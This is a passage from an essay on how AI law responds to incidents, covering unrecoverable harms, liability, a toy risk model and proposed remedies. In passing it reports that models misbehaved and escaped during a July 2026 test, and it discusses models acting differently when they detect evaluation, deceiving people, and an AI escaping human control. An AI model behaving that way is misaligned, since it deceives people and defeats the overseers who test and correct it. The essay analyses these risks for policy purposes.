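How quickly regulators respond also depends on their willingness to use the powers they already have. Authorities in the other 26 member states could apply the same data protection law as Italy's, but none of them blocked ChatGPT. Italy's authority was unusually willing to act. In February 2023 it had already ordered the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data. American regulators took 39 months after Herzberg's death to use their power to demand crash reports.

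The measured delay also depends on the starting point. Italy's order against ChatGPT came 120 days after the chatbot's release but only ten days after the breach, so it can count as a response to a new technology or to an incident.

### Attention without a disaster

If harms lead to laws mainly by attracting attention, other events that attract as much attention might also lead to laws. The release of ChatGPT is the best example. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) describes a dramatic rise in public interest in AI, measured by Google searches, immediately after the release. The analyst who measured the lags also counted AI regulatory events of every kind from 2015 to 2025. They rose from 0.15 a month (about one every seven months) before the release to 1.00 a month after it, without any major disaster.

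News coverage of AI was unusually positive in the same period, which suggests that alarm is not the only thing that produces regulation. But the analyst could not determine from statistical tests whether public attention led to regulation or the two rose together. The years after ChatGPT's release may have passed "without a disaster," but they included harms such as the school deepfakes, the Cruise crash and the first chatbot deaths.

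Older evidence from the United States supports the same conclusion. *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* (2018) covers federal laws from 1989 onwards and finds that fewer than half, about 42%, followed a period when news coverage concentrated on particular ways of framing the subject. The paper argues that the coverage helped cause these laws, but a campaign for a bill could also have produced both the coverage and the votes.

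Attention seems to explain the timing of AI laws better than their content. Attention alone does not explain why legislatures chose suicide protocols after Setzer's death, or duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release. It also does not guarantee a law, as the bills that followed the Hugging Face breach show.

The pattern of incident first, law later fairly describes many laws on particular products, such as deepfake tools, companion chatbots and driverless cars. It fits the broad laws on frontier models less well. Most incidents change no law, so the pattern is a poor way to predict what will follow any single incident.

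It is still unknown how many AI laws follow this pattern. More than 28 US states had passed some form of AI legislation by the end of 2025, according to eTrade for all, but the studies of incidents do not trace those laws to their causes. Tracing them would require a strict test of what counts as a cause, because with thousands of incidents on record, a bill's sponsor can almost always find a recent one to cite, whether or not the bill would cover it. The sponsor of Illinois's frontier-model law, for example, cited a recent incident.

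## If the first serious incident cannot be undone

After every incident described so far, legislatures, courts and regulators could still respond, even if it took them years. An unrecoverable incident is a harm so large or lasting that society could not repair it or legislate in response. No AI system has caused one. Researchers worry most about a pandemic from a pathogen designed with AI's help, and about a highly capable AI system that permanently escapes human control.

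### The argument step by step

The case for preparing in advance runs as follows:

1. Governments mostly write safety laws after a harm.
2. This protects people only if someone notices the harm, investigators trace it to its cause, society survives it, and an adequate law takes effect before something worse happens.
3. An AI incident could be unrecoverable.
4. Nobody could learn from such an incident by legislating afterwards.
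5. Any protection against it therefore has to exist beforehand.

The fourth step is true by definition. Deepfakes, wrongful arrests and driverless-car crashes all illustrate the first two steps, so most of the dispute is about the third. The conclusion does not require lawmakers to act without evidence, because a law that followed a smaller incident would be enough if it came in time. The protection also does not have to be a law, since a stockpile of vaccines might be enough.

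In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished endurable risks, from which the victims can recover, from terminal ones, which destroy or permanently cripple them. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible but endurable in this sense. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error because these happened many times and left survivors. Bostrom calls this reactive approach "unworkable" for existential risks, by which he means risks that are terminal for humanity as a whole.

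Harm can be permanent without threatening humanity. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) breaks irreversibility into four questions: whether anyone can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems, and return society to its earlier state. If thieves copied a frontier model, the developer could repair its servers within days but might never regain control of the copy.

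People may also fail to notice a harm or trace its cause. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* points out that people might pass a point of no return while feeling content. Tracing a pandemic to AI could be especially difficult. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay whose authors want to halt frontier AI development, notes that scientists have not settled where COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza came from. Even if investigators proved that a person had made the pathogen, they would still have to show that AI had helped. The developer might have deleted the relevant conversations or might prefer not to disclose them, and a careful culprit would avoid monitored services.

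People may disagree about what an incident means even when the facts are clear. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who said after a Microsoft chatbot behaved alarmingly in 2023 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone else can see the same event as a minor bug that engineers can easily patch.

### Why lawsuits are not enough

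Courts might offer some protection without a new law, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it caused, whether it would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run.

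Liability works poorly for very large harms because the injurer may be unable to pay for them. Lawyers call an injurer "judgment proof" if it cannot pay everything it owes, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how people behave when they know this in advance. Suppose an AI project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer would have $200 billion left to pay claims. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $200 million. A $500 million precaution that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the developer more than it saved. According to Shavell (2005), someone in this position takes too little care and also engages in the dangerous activity too often.

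A high stock market value does not guarantee that a company could compensate victims, since much of that value would vanish once investors learned what had happened. In the worst case, there might be no working court to sue in. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible.

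Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment, but he did not think regulation was enough by itself. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), found that regulators also fail to reduce risk by the right amount, because they know too little about it, and that liability and regulation generally work best together. Frontier AI is an extreme case of both problems, because the possible harm is far larger than any company's assets and officials know much less about the models than the people who train them.

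### A toy model

A simple model shows how the conditions combine. Its numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Warning incidents occur at a rate of *w* a year, and a share *q* of them lead to an adequate law, which takes effect *L* years later. Unrecoverable incidents occur at a rate of *m* a year. The chance that one happens before the law takes effect is

*P* = *m*/(*m* + *wq*) + (*wq*/(*m* + *wq*)) × (1 − exp(−*mL*))

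The first term is the chance that an unrecoverable incident comes before any warning that would have led to a law. The second covers cases where the warning comes first but the incident happens while legislators are still drafting, debating or phasing in the law.

Suppose there are two warnings a year (*w* = 2), 7% of them lead to a law (*q* = 0.07), the law takes three years (*L* = 3), and the chance of an unrecoverable incident is about 2% a year (*m* = 0.02). The 7% is the share of recorded AI incidents followed by a change in law or policy, and three years is close to the median lag for rules that followed an AI incident. The other two numbers are guesses. The first term is then 12.5% and the second is 5.1%, for a total of about 18%.

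| Change to the starting assumptions | Chance that the law comes too late |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| The law takes 18 months | 15.1% |
| The law takes effect immediately after the warning | 12.5% |
| Twice as many warnings lead to a law | 12.1% |
| Unrecoverable incidents are half as likely each year | 9.4% |
| Unrecoverable incidents are a tenth as likely each year | 2.0% |
| One warning every five years | 61.2% |

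Doubling the share of warnings that lead to a law helps slightly more than eliminating the delay between such a warning and the law. This is because the average wait for a warning that leads to a law is about seven years, more than twice that delay. This assumes that most warnings lead to no law. If half of them led to laws, shortening the delay would help more.

Halving the yearly danger has the same effect as both doubling the share of useful warnings and halving the lag, because the result depends only on the ratios between the rates and the lag. A precaution that reduces the danger now can therefore help as much as a large improvement in how legislatures respond.

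The model's most optimistic assumption is that the law then works perfectly. If it only halved the danger, the remaining 1% a year would add up to a 26% chance over the next 30 years. The model also assumes that all the rates stay constant, although the danger would probably grow as AI systems become more capable. Other assumptions are too pessimistic. The model assumes that legislators never act without a warning, although California did with SB 53, and that companies never fix a problem themselves. The 7% comes from a collection of mostly minor incidents, and legislators are presumably more likely to respond to a serious one, though not necessarily with an adequate law.

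### Are these dangers too speculative?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the third step of the argument. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, calls catastrophe from an AI system with unintended goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the matter. They see nuclear war as different because more observation would not tell anyone whether it will happen.

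Their main reason for doubt is that organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

The July 2026 breach supports them in one respect, since the models' misbehaviour was discovered while the damage was small. But the attack happened during a test, and one of the models had not been released. Caution about which jobs to give an AI system does not prevent damage it does before it has been given any.

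A speculative risk can also justify action before anyone knows whether it is real. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a risk because the people deciding could not yet be sure. They sensibly did the calculations before the test. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research too, so the disagreement is over what developers may do until the results arrive. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that policymakers can set such risks aside as a separate category.

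Estimates of the danger differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. The disagreement was at least as wide in 2026. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* assumes that if anybody builds superintelligence (AI more intelligent than all humans) with anything like today's understanding, everyone will die. Narayanan and Kapoor still thought in May that better ordinary policymaking could handle the risks. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply published the same month, argues that events have already overtaken some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will.

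Narayanan and Kapoor object to any use of such estimates, because nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model to base them on. This is a fair criticism of the toy model. The experts' 3%, spread evenly over the century, is about 0.04% a year, a fiftieth of the value used above. Using it would reduce the model's 18% to about 0.4%. Extinction is only one kind of unrecoverable incident, so the figure for all such incidents should be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

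A government that does nothing because it lacks a good estimate is, in effect, treating the risk as very small. Even a 0.4% chance of an unrecoverable disaster would justify cheap measures such as incident reporting. Stopping AI development would be much harder to justify at that probability, which is why people who want a halt usually rely on far higher estimates.

### Can society absorb the shock?

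Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, which means preparing to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they cite the early internet, when teenagers could knock major websites offline. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and released fixes faster, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. For biological weapons, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials and closer tracking of dangerous materials, since an attacker needs more than instructions from a chatbot.

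These measures would help even if AI proved harmless, and they do not require predicting which model is dangerous. They also weaken the third step of the argument, because a country that had prepared might survive a disaster that would otherwise overwhelm it.

Relying on resilience still requires early action, because hospitals, power grids and laboratories have to prepare before an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and they concede that governments have invested far too little in it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* puts COVID-19's toll at between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet says governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or clean indoor air. Resilience is most convincing against attacks that damage one system at a time. It would offer less protection against an AI system that could adapt to the defences, if anyone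 ever builds one.

### Will smaller incidents come first?

Many people expect a smaller incident to serve as a warning before one that cannot be undone, and the history of nuclear power partly supports this. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation, but it led American regulators to improve operator training and emergency planning. It did not prevent the far worse accident at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, seven years later. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents, largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the trust of both sides in the Cold War.

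Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, doubt that AI will follow this pattern. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI system capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any visible disaster would therefore probably come from a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. After an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, for example, developers could say they needed to build more powerful AI to defend against the next one.

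They also doubt that developers could learn enough from an accident. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could identify the probable causes, such as damaged wiring and a cabin full of pure oxygen, because they understood every component. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

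The claim that no warning would come depends on the AI system planning its attack and hiding its intentions. It is much weaker for human misuse, because some would-be attackers will be incompetent and investigators can learn from their failures. Yudkowsky and Soares are more persuasive about how people respond. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident was an obvious occasion to restrict that research. In August 2025, the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it, but the research was continuing largely unhindered around the world.

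*Warning shots for AI existential risk* assesses several possible incidents in more detail, including whether each would come in time, make a strong and sudden impression, surprise people, look like AI's fault, and turn people against further AI development. Cyberattacks on infrastructure often fail to make an impression. In 2015 an attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside cybersecurity remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline in the United States never reached the pipeline's control systems, but people noticed it because it caused fuel shortages and panic buying. People may also get used to repeated attacks before one is bad enough to prompt a response.

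The paper concludes that perhaps no warning shot would produce an appropriate response. Its standard is demanding: a response fails if it strengthens society's defences but leaves AI development alone. Narayanan and Kapoor would call the same response a success. In the toy model, the two sides would choose different values of *q* even if they agreed on every fact about what governments had done.

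A warning shot may not be necessary either. *Warning shots*, another 2026 essay, observes that concern about AI has grown very quickly since the start of the year and that job losses could create political support for limits without any catastrophe. Its author finds it grim that some people hope for a disaster that would persuade everyone else. Hoping for one is also a poor strategy, because people would die and the response might still be wrong. Whether or not a warning comes, the useful preparation is to draft the law, train the officials and decide who would be in charge.

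### The damage early controls can do

Early laws can aim at the wrong target and burden useful products, but those harms look small beside a disaster that cannot be undone. A more serious objection is that some controls could also do lasting damage. Narayanan and Kapoor are most wary of measures that restrict people on the basis of predicted harm, put the burden on companies rather than on the criminals who misuse their products, and bypass the normal lawmaking process. To keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands, governments might have to approve every release and ban downloadable models. New technologies would keep raising the same fears, so these powers could become permanent.

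The US federal government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released his own encryption program, yet online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. Weil (2024) writes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that American regulation has almost entirely stifled the development of nuclear energy since Congress tightened the rules in 1974, even though nuclear plants have proved much safer than those burning coal or gas.

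Supporters of early action can reply that a bad law is easier to undo than a catastrophe. Courts and the executive branch eventually removed most of the encryption restrictions. But the nuclear rules have lasted half a century, and pollution from the fossil fuels used instead of nuclear power has presumably killed people.

Some controls could also be irreversible. If licensing left only a few companies or one government with the most powerful AI, they might use it to stop everyone else from changing the rules. Bostrom's categories of existential disaster include one in which humanity survives but its potential is permanently blocked. Anyone worried about irreversible harm therefore has a reason to reject controls that concentrate power and to prefer, as Collingridge advised, rules that a later legislature could easily repeal.

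### What each remedy could repair

The main proposals address different conditions in the second step of the argument.

| Instrument | What it would improve | Can it work before any incident? | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reporting | Noticing the danger and tracing its cause | No | Aviation investigations |
| Emergency powers granted in advance | Containing an incident so that society survives it | No, but it can work during the first one | California's power to suspend driverless-car permits immediately |
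| Duties triggered by measured capabilities | Having a law in force in time | Yes | The risk tiers that developers define under the EU code of practice |
| Licensing | Preventing the incident | Yes | US approval of new drugs |
| Rules an agency can update | Making the law adequate and shortening the lag | Yes | The European Commission's power to change the AI Act's computing threshold |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Making developers pay for risks they could never compensate | Only as a deterrent | None |

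The instruments that officials can use before any incident are also the ones that require the most advance knowledge of the danger, so the Collingridge dilemma limits all of them.

**Near-miss reporting.** Like Arnold and Llerena, Gomez and colleagues want the theft of a model or a loss of control to count as an incident before anyone is hurt. They also include cases where a model helps someone with a weapon of mass destruction. Their precedent is international health law, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. They would also group small incidents that share a cause, as EU rules already require banks to do with computer failures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a similar plan to track signs that people are losing control of AI systems and report those signs to policymakers.

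The main weakness is that a company cannot report what it has not noticed, and OpenAI did not notice the July escape for days. Deciding which events matter is also difficult. When Gomez and colleagues tried their own criteria on ten incidents, the criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, even though their paper labels it a near miss.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident and that the agency then coordinate its containment. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system is not a threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, so the definition would adapt to each new model without a new statute.

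Emergency powers are useful against a harm that builds over days or weeks, such as an outbreak or a spreading cyberattack. They do little if the damage is complete before officials hear of it, or if copies of the model are already running elsewhere. Ortega's version covers only publicly released systems, although he says developers could extend it to internal ones. Officials could also abuse these powers, so a statute should at least make each order expire quickly and let a court review it.

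Legislators could now pass strict duties that apply only once a model has a dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice build a biological weapon. The law would already be in force when the danger arrived, which in the toy model reduces the lag to almost nothing. Companies with harmless products would pay little to comply.

This approach depends on the test being reliable. Developers might cheat, as Leicht warned, and the model itself might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deceit. That is plausible for today's models, but a law that relied on these methods for much stronger ones would fail when people most needed it.

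A licensing requirement can stop a dangerous model before anyone releases or even trains it. The FDA's review under the 1938 drug law, for example, helped spare Americans the worst of thalidomide.

But the FDA could ask for meaningful evidence. Weil points out that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody knows how to do the same for an AI system of unlimited ability, so only a global ban on systems beyond some level of ability could guarantee safety. A licensing office might refuse every model or approve models because their paperwork was impressive. Criminals and foreign developers could ignore the licensing rules. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones, so a licence might gain only that much time. A few months could still be useful if hospitals and software companies used them to prepare.

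Ortega would let the agency investigate each incident and then update its rules so that every relevant developer must fix the same weakness, much as aviation authorities change the rules for all airlines after one crash. Lessons from one company's near miss could then protect its competitors' customers without a vote in the legislature.

Weil expects some of an agency's rules to be too strict and others too lax, because its staff understand frontier models less well than the laboratories do. He adds that prescriptive rules help spread established safety practices but do little to make companies look for new ones. An agency may also decline to act, as NHTSA did for three years after Elaine Herzberg's death.

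Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to try to solve Shavell's problem, making developers pay while they still can. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary compensation would be $10 million. If the court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost was $2 billion, so each participant would receive a further $20 million.

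The 0.2% would be little more than a guess, and a court that chose 0.02% would award a tenth as much. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same guess, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. US law is another obstacle, because courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to approve a large multiple of the compensation. Here the multiple would be 200. A statute could remove the malice requirement, but it could not override the constitutional limits on excessive awards. Legislators would also have to pass it before the near miss, because of the limits on backdating.

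The proposal also gives developers an incentive to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits, even if doing so doesn't reduce the catastrophic risk behind them. Weil accepts this in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and says the damages should depend heavily on how closely the harm is related to the larger danger. Weil (2024) also concedes in *The limits of liability* that if an unrecoverable incident came without any warning shot, there would be no earlier case in which to award the damages.

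He would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that a developer would have to persuade a cautious insurer to cover a model before releasing it. An insurer cannot pay for a trillion-dollar disaster either, so it would charge mainly for the smaller claims it expected to pay. Developers could move to countries with weaker rules, where foreign victims might struggle to collect. Damages would also do little to restrain governments that use such systems, because the law often shields them from lawsuits and their officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.
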